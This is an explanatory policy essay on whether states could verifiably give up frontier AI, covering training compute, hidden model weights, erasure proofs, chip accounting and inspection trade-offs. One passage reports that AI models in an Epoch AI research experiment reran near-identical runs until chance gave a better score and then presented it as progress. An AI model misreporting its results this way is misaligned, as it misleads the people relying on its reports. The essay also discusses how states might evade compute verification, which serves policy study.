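Suppose instead that a state wants a model of its own and has kept its chips. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at most. If training uses 40 per cent of that, the run takes

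4 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds

or about 2.8 million chip-hours. With 4,000 chips, it would last 29 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $5.6 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments. Four thousand is a realistic number. SnipVote's *Mistral’s new 1T model aims to leapfrog closed and open rivals* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch report, gives it as the number of Nvidia chips that Mistral used for Large 4.

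DeepSeek-R1 is now well behind the frontier, and leading companies seldom publish what their best models took to train. A run a hundred times larger would take 4,000 H100s almost eight years. A state with 100,000 of them could finish in about four months, for some $560 million. Newer chips would shorten both times. A state that had kept its code and notes would also save a great deal by not repeating the experiments that led to the final run.

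Retraining to the same ability also takes less compute every year, as researchers find more efficient methods. In 2024 researchers connected with Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate it falls to an eighth in two years, so a run that took 4,000 chips for 29 days would need only 500 of the same chips for the same time.

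Nuclear weapons have no real equivalent of this. Better centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper, but a state still needs about 12 tonnes of natural uranium to produce the illustrative 55-kilogram core, the same amount as in 1979.

Because of this trend, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would have broken the ban in 2025. If the compute needed to train such a model keeps halving every eight months, a developer could train one legally after 16 months, and without monitoring after about six years. Chip limits alone would therefore work only for a while, unless governments kept lowering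 them.

### Could governments stop the research?

Scher asks how governments could check that nobody was doing forbidden AI research. One difficulty is that some of it needs little equipment. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, a colleague, of the new methods used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For about half of these methods, the developers needed fewer than eight H100s (the number in one server) or their equivalent. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

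However, a method that works on one server may not work in a frontier model. Engineers in the industry report that many ideas look promising in small experiments and fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances have shown their full benefit only at scale. Telling the good ideas from the bad therefore requires large experiments, which are much easier to detect. One server would also be far too slow for the final training, since its eight H100s would need about 40 years to repeat the DeepSeek-R1 run.

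Few people have the experience to manage such a run, and their know-how is probably the closest thing AI has to the bomb-maker's tacit knowledge. Scher's rough estimates of how many researchers matter range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Tens of thousands seems reasonable to Scher, which is far more than the fifty bomb designers in the United States but few enough for governments to identify most of them.

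Scher lists 28 measures that governments could use. Eight are for finding or deterring secret projects, and include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, and include resident auditors and software that screens their code for banned work. Five would check what known chips are doing, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some measures, such as educating researchers, would not count as verification in the usual sense because they only make cheating less likely.

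Many of these checks have precedents. American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none has ever done so. Others, particularly checks on how chips are used, still need a lot of development.

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. Neither would give a state the kind of proof that inspectors got from South Africa's uranium accounts. The absence of a whistleblower does not show that there is no violation. A legal ban would help by scaring off investors and most researchers. Scher guesses that total effort might fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure also fits the world as a whole better than it fits a government determined to cheat,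 which could protect its scientists from prosecution and pay them well.

### Can AI systems replace the researchers?

The limited number of experts slows a state down only as long as it needs them. If AI systems could do the research themselves, a state that had hidden a good model could use it in place of a research team. Scher writes that the state would then lack only compute.

AI models can't yet automate AI research, according to an experiment by Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a research problem that human scientists had recently solved. The models had to invent a better way to improve an AI model after its initial training. They had not seen the human solution and had no internet access, but each had 3,000 hours of chip time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent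 of the human method's gain, mostly by adapting older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method made no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then presented the result as progress.

The follow-up tests are more relevant to a state trying to rebuild, because such a state would often already know the method and only have to make it work. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seem to have memorised the human solution from their training data. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score of the models tested, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so, as with the Soviet engineers and Fuchs's description, having the solution was not enough to reproduce it.

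This is one problem in one area of research, and the models needed only to match a result good enough to publish. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that agents still lack creativity and judgement, and that even better ones might run short of compute or real-world data. But the limitation may not last, since Owen and Bye found that recent models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR found a similar trend in November, with the length of task a model can complete doubling about every 3.6 months.

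MacKenzie and Spinardi could hope that nuclear skills would fade because people cannot copy skills the way they copy documents. If AI systems learn to run frontier research, that distinction will no longer be a reason to expect AI skills to fade. A model's weights hold abilities that nobody can write out as instructions, yet anyone with the file can copy them exactly. A state could then dismiss all its researchers, let them forget what they knew, and still have their skills in a stored copy of the weights.

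### Do old weights lose their value?

Hidden weights do not decay. Ukraine's warheads would have worn out within 10 to 15 years and needed fresh tritium in the meantime, but a copy of a model will work as well in 2036 as it did in 2026. It will, however, fall behind newer models. METR measures a model by the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The best public models reached about 27 hours in November 2026. If that figure kept doubling every 3.6 months, new models a year later would manage tasks of about 270 hours, while the hidden copy would still manage about 27.

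Whether that gap protects anyone depends on how the model is used. An old model soon loses much of its value for hacking, because defenders with newer models will have found and fixed the flaws it can exploit. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would remain almost as dangerous after ten years, however far the frontier had moved, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be fixed the way software flaws can.

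The owner can also improve an old model without repeating pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, by giving K3's existing weights much more of the later training, on tasks from hundreds of fields. The new version came out 99 days after K3 and scored about 55 on a general index, up from about 44, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). A state with a hidden copy and a moderate number of chips could try the same thing, and use any methods other researchers had published since.

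A secretly kept copy of a model would be more valuable under a worldwide halt than if only one state gave up its AI. In the second case, other states could keep advancing, and the copy would fall behind within a year or two. But if every state stopped at the same level, a copy from just before the halt would stay at the frontier for as long as the halt lasted, and a state that had actually deleted its weights would have nothing to match it.

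## Can a state prove that it has deleted a model's weights?

A state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights. It can prove that it has wiped a particular machine, but that does not show whether a copy survives on another. The best exception would be a model encrypted from the first day of training, with another government holding one of the keys, but the two governments would have to arrange this before the model existed.

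### Presence and absence

It is much harder for a state to show that it has no powerful AI model than to show that it has one, as Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state can easily show that it has such a model by letting others watch the model work, much as a nuclear test shows that a state has a bomb. To show that it has none, a government could open a known laboratory and give a credible account of the work there, but it would struggle to show that no other team is doing forbidden work elsewhere.

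Inspectors can more easily check that a declaration is complete when the items declared exist in a known and limited quantity. If a country has 100,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for 95,000, any secret work has to run on the other 5,000. Weights have no such total, because a state can turn one copy into a thousand within a day without using up anything whose absence an inspector could notice.

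The uranium balance in South Africa worked because producing each kilogram of HEU had left behind a much larger amount of waste. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* contrasts uranium with AI chips, whose past use an inspector can't easily determine because "computations do not leave physical traces". Computers keep logs, but the state that owns the computers controls those logs, and inspectors have no stock of material to check them against. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state could in theory control its data, but that credibly showing nobody had copied it would be "extremely difficult".

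### How a device can prove that it is empty

The narrower problem of showing that one device is empty has a good solution, called a proof of secure erasure. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, introduced it in 2010 as a way to clear malicious software from cheap devices such as wireless sensors. Suppose a device can store exactly *n* bits. The simplest version has four steps:

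1. The verifier generates *n* random bits and sends them to the device.
2. The device writes them over everything in its memory.
3. Once it has received them all, the device sends them back.
4. The verifier checks that they match.

Random data cannot be compressed, so the device can store all of it only by erasing everything else. If it kept 128 bits of old data, it would have to guess 128 bits of the new data, with a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of success, or about 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

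Sending all the random data back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device replies with only a short checksum. Calculating the checksum requires a key, which is the last part of the random data. The device therefore can't start the calculation until the key arrives, and by then it must have stored all the earlier data. With an ordinary checksum, the device could update the result as the data arrived and throw the data away. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28.

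The device can save more time by calculating the checksum over a random sample of its memory. Perito and Tsudik give the example of a memory with 5,120 blocks, of which the verifier checks 512. If the device had kept old data in 1 per cent of the blocks, the chance of catching it would be

1 − 0.99<sup>512</sup> ≈ 99.4 per cent

The paper prints 99.94 per cent, apparently a slip, but either figure would be good enough for most purposes.

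The proof holds only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has and nobody has altered the hardware. A small part of the memory must be permanently read-only, to hold the program that carries out the steps. The device must get no outside help while the test runs.

These assumptions are reasonable for a sensor infected with a virus, but less safe for a government's own computers, because the government could have added memory or changed the circuits. Inspectors would therefore have to examine each machine before testing it. At that point they could instead watch its drives being shredded, which would be just as convincing and would also prevent forensic recovery. The protocol's main advantage is that the owner can keep using expensive hardware afterwards.

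### Ruling out a helper

A compromised device could pass the random data to a second computer, which would work out the reply. Perito and Tsudik assumed this could not happen, and suggested jamming the device's radio to make sure.

Trujillo-Rasua proved in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) that some restriction of this kind is necessary. No protocol is secure if the helper can be right next to the verifier, but a secure protocol exists if the helper has to stay at least some distance away, however small.

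*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols that use this result. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and measures how long each reply takes. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond must have come from no more than 150 metres away. The device can still communicate with a distant helper, but the helper's answers will arrive too late. In two of the protocols, the verifier sends a short random seed instead of a memory-sized file, and the device uses the seed to calculate the data that will fill its memory.

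A year later, *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reported the first comparison of such protocols on real devices. It tested seven of them on three small microcontrollers, with a laptop a metre away as the verifier. At each protocol's fastest settings, erasing 2 to 8 kilobytes took 1.3 to 31 seconds. The 1.3-second result came from a protocol that guarantees erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory. The three protocols that resist cheating with a distant helper used 71 timed questions to guarantee that the device had erased 90 per cent of the memory, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device would pass. Guaranteeing 99 per cent would have taken hundreds of questions.

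### From a sensor to a data centre

The smallest version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is 1.4 terabytes, more than 170 million times larger than the biggest memory in those tests. At this scale, a guarantee that covers 90 per cent of the memory is not enough. The unproven tenth of an 8-kilobyte memory is too small to hold anything of interest, but a tenth of a server with 20 terabytes of storage is 2 terabytes, which could hold the whole model.

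Time is a smaller problem. A large data centre might have an exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage. Filling it with random data over a single 10-gigabit link would take 25 years, but a thousand links could do it in about nine days. Generating the data on site from short seeds would avoid the limit on network speed.

The machines would also all have to be full at the same time, because otherwise the state could keep the weights on one while inspectors tested another. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar precaution for checking which models a set of chips has loaded. The verifier would challenge every declared chip at once, so that the state could not use one chip to answer a challenge meant for another.

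In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested timed memory checks on AI chips. The verifier first places a large block of random data in the chip's fast memory. At unpredictable moments, it requests a calculation that uses scattered pieces of that data. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the calculation takes noticeably longer. The researchers describe such results as indicators, not proofs. Their method can identify the type of chip that performed the calculation but not the individual chip, so another chip of the same type could be used instead.

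These are engineering problems, and enough money and access could probably solve most of them. Inspectors could then become confident that none of the computers a state had declared still held the weights.

### The computer that nobody has declared

All of these protocols begin when a verifier sends data to a device. If the state copied the weights to another drive a week earlier, the device will still pass because it really is empty. Timing the replies stops another computer from answering for the device, but it doesn't stop that computer from storing the weights.

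Inspectors also cannot sample a country's drives the way Perito and Tsudik sampled a memory. Checking 512 blocks was so effective because the verifier knew there were 5,120 and could pick any of them. Nobody has a list of every drive in a country. Even Switzerland, which wanted to destroy the Tinner files, overlooked 39 binders in a government archive.

Inspectors can still search, and a search that finds nothing is some evidence that nothing is there. How much depends on how likely the search was to find a copy if one existed. Suppose other governments start out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has hidden a copy. If a search would find an existing copy with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a hidden copy after a clean search as

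0.3 × (1 − *d*) / [0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7]

| Chance that the search would find a copy | Remaining doubt, starting from 30% | Remaining doubt, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 59% |
| 50% | 18% | 43% |
| 90% | 4% | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

If inspectors initially see a 30 per cent chance that a state has kept a copy of the weights, a search that would find a copy only 5 per cent of the time is almost worthless. An honest state that agreed to it would lower that figure only to 29 per cent, and the inspectors might learn a good deal about its military sites. A search that would find a copy 90 per cent of the time would lower the figure to 4 per cent if it found nothing.

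Repeating a weak search would help less than if the searches were independent, since a hiding place that defeats the first search will probably defeat the next one too. Forty-five independent searches, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would be as good as one search with a 90 per cent chance.

These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a search finds hidden weights. A drive is so easy to hide that the true figure for a physical search of a large country is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Intelligence agencies might do much better if they had a source inside the programme.

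How much doubt to accept is a political decision. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the 1963 negotiations over a ban on nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Earthquake detectors could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a technical calculation. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

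### Destroying the key instead of the file

Encryption offers a way to avoid the search, because an encrypted file is useless without its key. If nobody has ever had a readable copy of the weights, destroying the key disables every copy at once, including those that inspectors would never find.

Harack and colleagues describe a data centre that could work this way. Special hardware at its gateway encrypts everything that leaves, with one key from the owner and one from the verifying government. Either side can copy the encrypted files, but neither can read them alone. A neutral country could hold a third key.

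They propose this as a way to control what leaves a data centre, but it could also make it possible to surrender a model. The verifying government would destroy its own key, and the owner could keep any number of encrypted copies. Instead of relying on the owner's claim to have deleted the weights, the verifier would only need to be sure that it had destroyed its own key and that no readable copy had ever escaped.

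The second condition is harder to meet, because chips normally need readable weights to run a model. In an appendix, Harack and colleagues outline a way to bind a model to a single device. They would enclose the chip in a material whose tiny physical irregularities serve as the encryption key, so that opening or bending the enclosure would destroy the key. The device would encrypt the model as it was loaded, then blow internal fuses so that nobody could install another model. The weights in memory would never be readable without the key.

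They call this speculative and do not know whether the enclosure would survive ordinary use. It is meant for devices that leave their maker's possession, and it has no jointly held key. A frontier model that a state could surrender would need both such an enclosure and a jointly held key, across thousands of chips working together.

The state would also have years to attack chips in its own buildings. Ukraine had a similar opportunity while Moscow held the launch codes for its missiles, and American officials worried that Ukrainian engineers would eventually get round the codes. Existing chip security is not designed to withstand such attacks. According to Monfared and colleagues, researchers have broken the protected mode of Nvidia's chips at low cost, and Nvidia says the mode is not meant to resist advanced physical attacks.

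All of this has to be ready before training starts. Both governments would need to inspect the chips, the network equipment and the building, and confirm that data could leave only through the gateway. They would have to control who went in and what those people carried. Developers save intermediate versions of a model throughout training, and each would have to stay inside or leave encrypted.

Encrypting the weights after training would not work, because it does not affect any readable copy made earlier. The verifier would need proof that no such copy existed, which it cannot get. Key destruction is therefore an option only for future models, not for frontier models that developers have already trained without encryption.

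Even a future model could leak. Harack and colleagues warn that inspectors who see all the traffic leaving a data centre will not understand all of it, and recommend combining the gateway with other checks. They add that no civilian AI data centre is currently thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, and that reaching that standard would take years. The owner could also carry some of the protected model's abilities outside by training an ordinary model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

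This would also be hard to accept politically, because a rival government would hold a veto over the state's best model from its first day. Governments might accept that in a joint project, but few would agree to it while racing each other.

Locking the chips could also make hidden copies useless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers tamper-proof chips that would block forbidden work, even in a data centre that inspectors did not know about. However, the lock would have to detect a forbidden model, and the same study lists identifying disguised weights as an unsolved problem. The lock would also not affect chips that companies had already sold without it.

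### Proofs about a disclosed model

Some proposals would verify AI disarmament with cryptography alone. Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argue that disarmament law should regulate model weights and the history of their training instead of physical hardware. They would sort models into legal tiers by a risk score:

*R* = α log<sub>10</sub>(*C*) + β*D* + γ*A*

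*C* is the model's computational scale, *D* is the sensitivity of its data, and *A* is its autonomy. The Greek letters set how much each counts. An international oversight organisation would then use zero-knowledge proofs and watermarks to check that models complied with the rules.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint that fits only one set of weights, then prove that the model with that fingerprint gives a particular answer to a test question. This could be very useful to a state that planned to keep its AI but accept limits on it, because rivals could check the limits without seeing the weights.

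The proof does not help verify that a state has surrendered its models, because it covers only the model with that fingerprint. A state with two models could answer every question about the first without disclosing the second. Watermarks could similarly help inspectors recognise a forbidden copy once they had it, but would not help them find it.

If *C* measures the compute used in training, the risk score can understate the danger of newer models. At the rate described earlier, the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, so it falls to a tenth in a little over two years. A new model with the same ability would then score lower by α, and might drop into a more lenient tier despite being just as dangerous.

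Such proofs have limits even when a company cooperates. Researchers have developed zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning that let a developer show it has removed someone's data from a model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that one such system cannot verify that the corrected model is the one the company now offers to users. Users would also have to check every later update to make sure their data had not been put back.

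### Sworn statements

American regulators have already ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, which made the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete every model or algorithm it had developed, even partly, with biometric information from the app's users, including images of their faces.

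As proof, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted them. It also had to file a compliance report after a year, keep records, hand over documents within ten days of a request, and let the FTC interview anyone at the company who agreed. The order would last 20 years. The deletion clause did not require a technical test or an outside examiner. It also let the company keep anything that the law or pending litigation required it to preserve, provided it told the FTC.

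The company, by then renamed Paravision, filed its report in 2022. All Paravision says about deletion in the public version is that it had submitted its written statements on time. It adds that the products it now sells were not trained on the app's data.

The FTC has used the same remedy since. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images from its face-recognition system and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that held copies to delete them.

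A sworn statement is reasonable evidence in cases like these. A company has little reason to risk criminal prosecution to keep an old face-recognition model, and the government can demand its documents and question its staff. None of this applies to a state giving up frontier AI. No court could try a government for perjury in the ordinary way, and a frontier model would be worth far more to a state than an old face-recognition model is to a company. A government's sworn statement would give inspectors a starting point, much as the inventory that South Africa sent to the IAEA in 1991 did.

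### Would an insider talk?

Scher expects whistleblowers to be one of the best ways of finding secret AI projects. A lack of reports is also evidence that there is no secret project, but its strength depends on how many people would know about one. Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden copy of the weights has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others.

| People who know | Chance that at least one reports it | Remaining doubt if nobody does, starting from 30% |
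|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 3% |

A secret enrichment plant needs a large staff, so years without anyone reporting one would be some evidence that it doesn't exist. But two or three people can copy a model's weights, and a government would choose them for their loyalty. Their chance of talking might be far below 5 per cent. Rewards, asylum and private interviews could raise it, but other governments would still have to guess how many people knew about the copy.

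Insiders are more likely to expose a hidden model that is in use than one that is only stored. Running a model on a large scale takes engineers, electricians and people to assign it tasks, and any of them might talk. Keeping the weights on a drive in a safe may involve nobody after the first day.

Whistleblowers can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the American government repeated his claims in public. Iraq could not disprove them. A state falsely accused of keeping a copy of its weights would find the accusation even harder to disprove, because the device holding the copy would be much smaller than a laboratory on a truck.

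### Copies in other hands

A state can only delete the copies it controls. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people who had already downloaded the weights kept sharing them.

Weights that a developer publishes deliberately, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, are just as hard to recall. The Chinese government could order people in China to delete their copies, but it couldn't compel users abroad to do the same. A promise to give up a published model would therefore be worth very little to other governments.

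Theft is harder to deal with than publication because the owner may not know it has happened. Harack and colleagues consider today's civilian data centres vulnerable. If they are right, a government could sincerely declare that it had destroyed every copy of a model while a foreign intelligence service still had one. If that copy later came to light, other governments would have to work out whether the state had lied or been robbed. A developer could make this easier by putting a different watermark in each copy it handed out, which would show investigators which copy had leaked but not how many more the thief had made.

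## Could inspectors remove or watch the chips instead?

Inspectors could probably find and control most of a country's AI chips, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies make them. A state that lost them could no longer run AI on a large scale, but it could still run a model it had secretly kept on just two or three servers.

Because the IAEA knew where South Africa's HEU was, it could accept that copies of the bomb drawings might survive. Removing or monitoring chips might let AI inspectors accept the same risk with copies of a model's weights, since weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto hardware.

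### Counting the chips

A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90 per cent of the market for making their most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own supply chain is growing but still small enough to watch. Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Inspectors at those factories could record each new chip and follow it to the data centre that installs it.

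Millions of chips are already in use, however, and nobody has tracked them centrally. For these, inspectors would need a balance like the one they drew up for South Africa's uranium:

undeclared chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

Suppose a country has made or imported 1.2 million chips, exported or destroyed 150,000, and declared 1 million. Then 50,000 are missing. Chips are easier to count than uranium because they come in whole units with serial numbers, whereas inspectors have to estimate how much uranium is left in a storage cylinder.

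Imported chips would be the hardest to account for. A manufacturer's sales records show who first bought a chip, but not where a reseller sent it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, in breach of American export controls. The Chinese government may know where many of these are and could declare them. But foreign inspectors who don't know whether 100,000 or 1 million were smuggled in cannot tell whether 50,000 are missing from the declaration. Inspectors had the same problem in South Africa, where nuclear waste had been badly measured.

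Scher and Thiergart would still rather track chips than search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres. Few hold AI chips, and it is hard to tell them from other computers at a distance. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites. Under their low-technology scheme, each country would register its chips, and inspectors would visit the declared sites to check a random sample against the register. Cameras would show whether anyone had removed chips between visits. These checks would test whether the declaration was correct, but inspectors would have to look beyond the declared sites to find out whether it was complete.

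How well they could do so depends on the size of the cluster, a group of chips that work together. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements with their figure of 700 watts per H100. The last column assumes fast, low-precision arithmetic.

| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips alone | How hard it is to find | Time to do 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Easy | About 3 hours |
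| 10,000 | 7 MW | Probably fairly easy | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 70 kW | Difficult from about this size down | 117 days |
| 16 | 11 kW | Very difficult | 2 years |

Satellites can detect the buildings, waste heat and power lines of the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use a similar amount of electricity, to check that none has become a data centre. For clusters too small to detect this way, they would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, payments to owners who hand over their chips, and undercover operations against smugglers. They expect to register every cluster above 10,000 chips on the first day and every cluster above 100 chips by day 100, but allow two years for the smallest.

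### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to establish what it is being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divides verification into checking that a state is using its declared chips as it says and checking that it has no large undeclared cluster. A state that wanted to cheat would evade the weaker check, so a very good system for monitoring declared chips achieves little if the search for undeclared ones is poor.

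For declared chips, inspectors could use compute accounting. A chip has a limited number of working hours in a month. The operator records which jobs used those hours, and inspectors repeat parts of some jobs on computers that both governments trust. If the results match, inspectors accept that those jobs took place. They then check that the hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

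The accounts have to be precise. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain. At 40 per cent of a chip's top speed, those hours supply

360,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 5.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

In just under two months, the state could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations inside that 5 per cent.

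The RAND paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if governments built it fully.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Hard to secure, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
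| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work the chips have done | Unsolved technical problems and a margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other governments may be unable to check the evidence |

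Governments could start using the last three fairly soon. According to the paper, a state could probably get round the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler method for preventing large training runs. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but allow only slow connections between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not work together efficiently to train a large model. Inspectors would not have to read any code. However, slow connections would not stop a state from running a model it had promised to delete.

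Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. They think devices fitted outside the chips might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to design and spread. The forecast depends on governments paying for the work and letting foreign equipment into their data centres.

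Harack and colleagues also find that a model's use is harder to regulate than its training. People use models in many places, often with private or secret data, and the same request can be legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. Most existing methods of proving that a particular model produced an answer take many times longer than producing the answer. In a rollback, regulating use matters more than regulating training because the forbidden model already exists.

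Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run only after it has finished learn that it happened but get no warning. By then the state may have copied the weights.

### What else would inspectors learn?

The same data centre may train a commercial chatbot, analyse intelligence and work for the armed forces. To work out the size of a training run, an inspector may ask how many chips it used, how they were connected and how much data they exchanged. The answers could also show how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites matter most in a war.

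Coe and Vaynman described this dilemma in 2020 in the context of inspecting military bases. They used the trade-off between transparency and security to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary, the problem is worst when satellites and other outside observation are not enough, and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) argue that the severity of this problem depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look like little else. A fermenter, by contrast, may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley thinks this helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no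 permanent inspection system, although disputes over export controls and biodefence also hindered efforts to create one.

AI falls somewhere between the two. A big chip cluster is about as visible as a missile base, but outsiders can't see whether a bank or an army is using it.

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. He considers a modest deal in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size, without having to stop any. Each government worries about what the other could infer from the data, so it discloses less. The other government then has more doubts, and opponents of the deal in that country demand more access, which worries the first government further. Better analysis adds to the fear because a rival can combine innocent-looking figures with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, and can store the data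 to analyse later with more capable AI.

Suppose inspectors could take ten different measurements at a data centre. They need at least four, and the host will allow up to six, so the two sides can agree. Better software then lets the inspectors manage with three. But it also extracts more secrets from each measurement, so the host will now allow only two, and the two sides can no longer agree.

Daley gives no example of this happening, and it need not happen. Harack and colleagues cite an opposite case from the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles made more agreements possible and helped lead to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. How much an inspection reveals depends on the method. Slower cables between groups of chips could reassure a rival while revealing little about the chips' work. Devices that read the traffic between chips could reveal a great deal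 unless they report only whether the state has complied. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what such devices collect, keep and pass on, but says nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

Some doubt would remain, and opponents could exploit it. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavern. This was physically possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. In a debate about AI, opponents could raise the possibility of a hidden cluster of a few dozen chips. Supporters could not rule it out, so they would have to argue that such a cluster didn't matter.

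### How much could a hidden cluster do?

Three ordinary servers with 24 H100s in total could run one copy of the 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Suppose a country has a million H100s and each copy can work on ten long tasks at once. The comparison between the rows does not depend on the number of tasks per copy.

| H100s | Share of the national fleet | Copies of the model | Tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
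| 24 | 0.0024% | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 4 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 41 | 410 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 416 | 4,160 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 41,666 | 416,660 |

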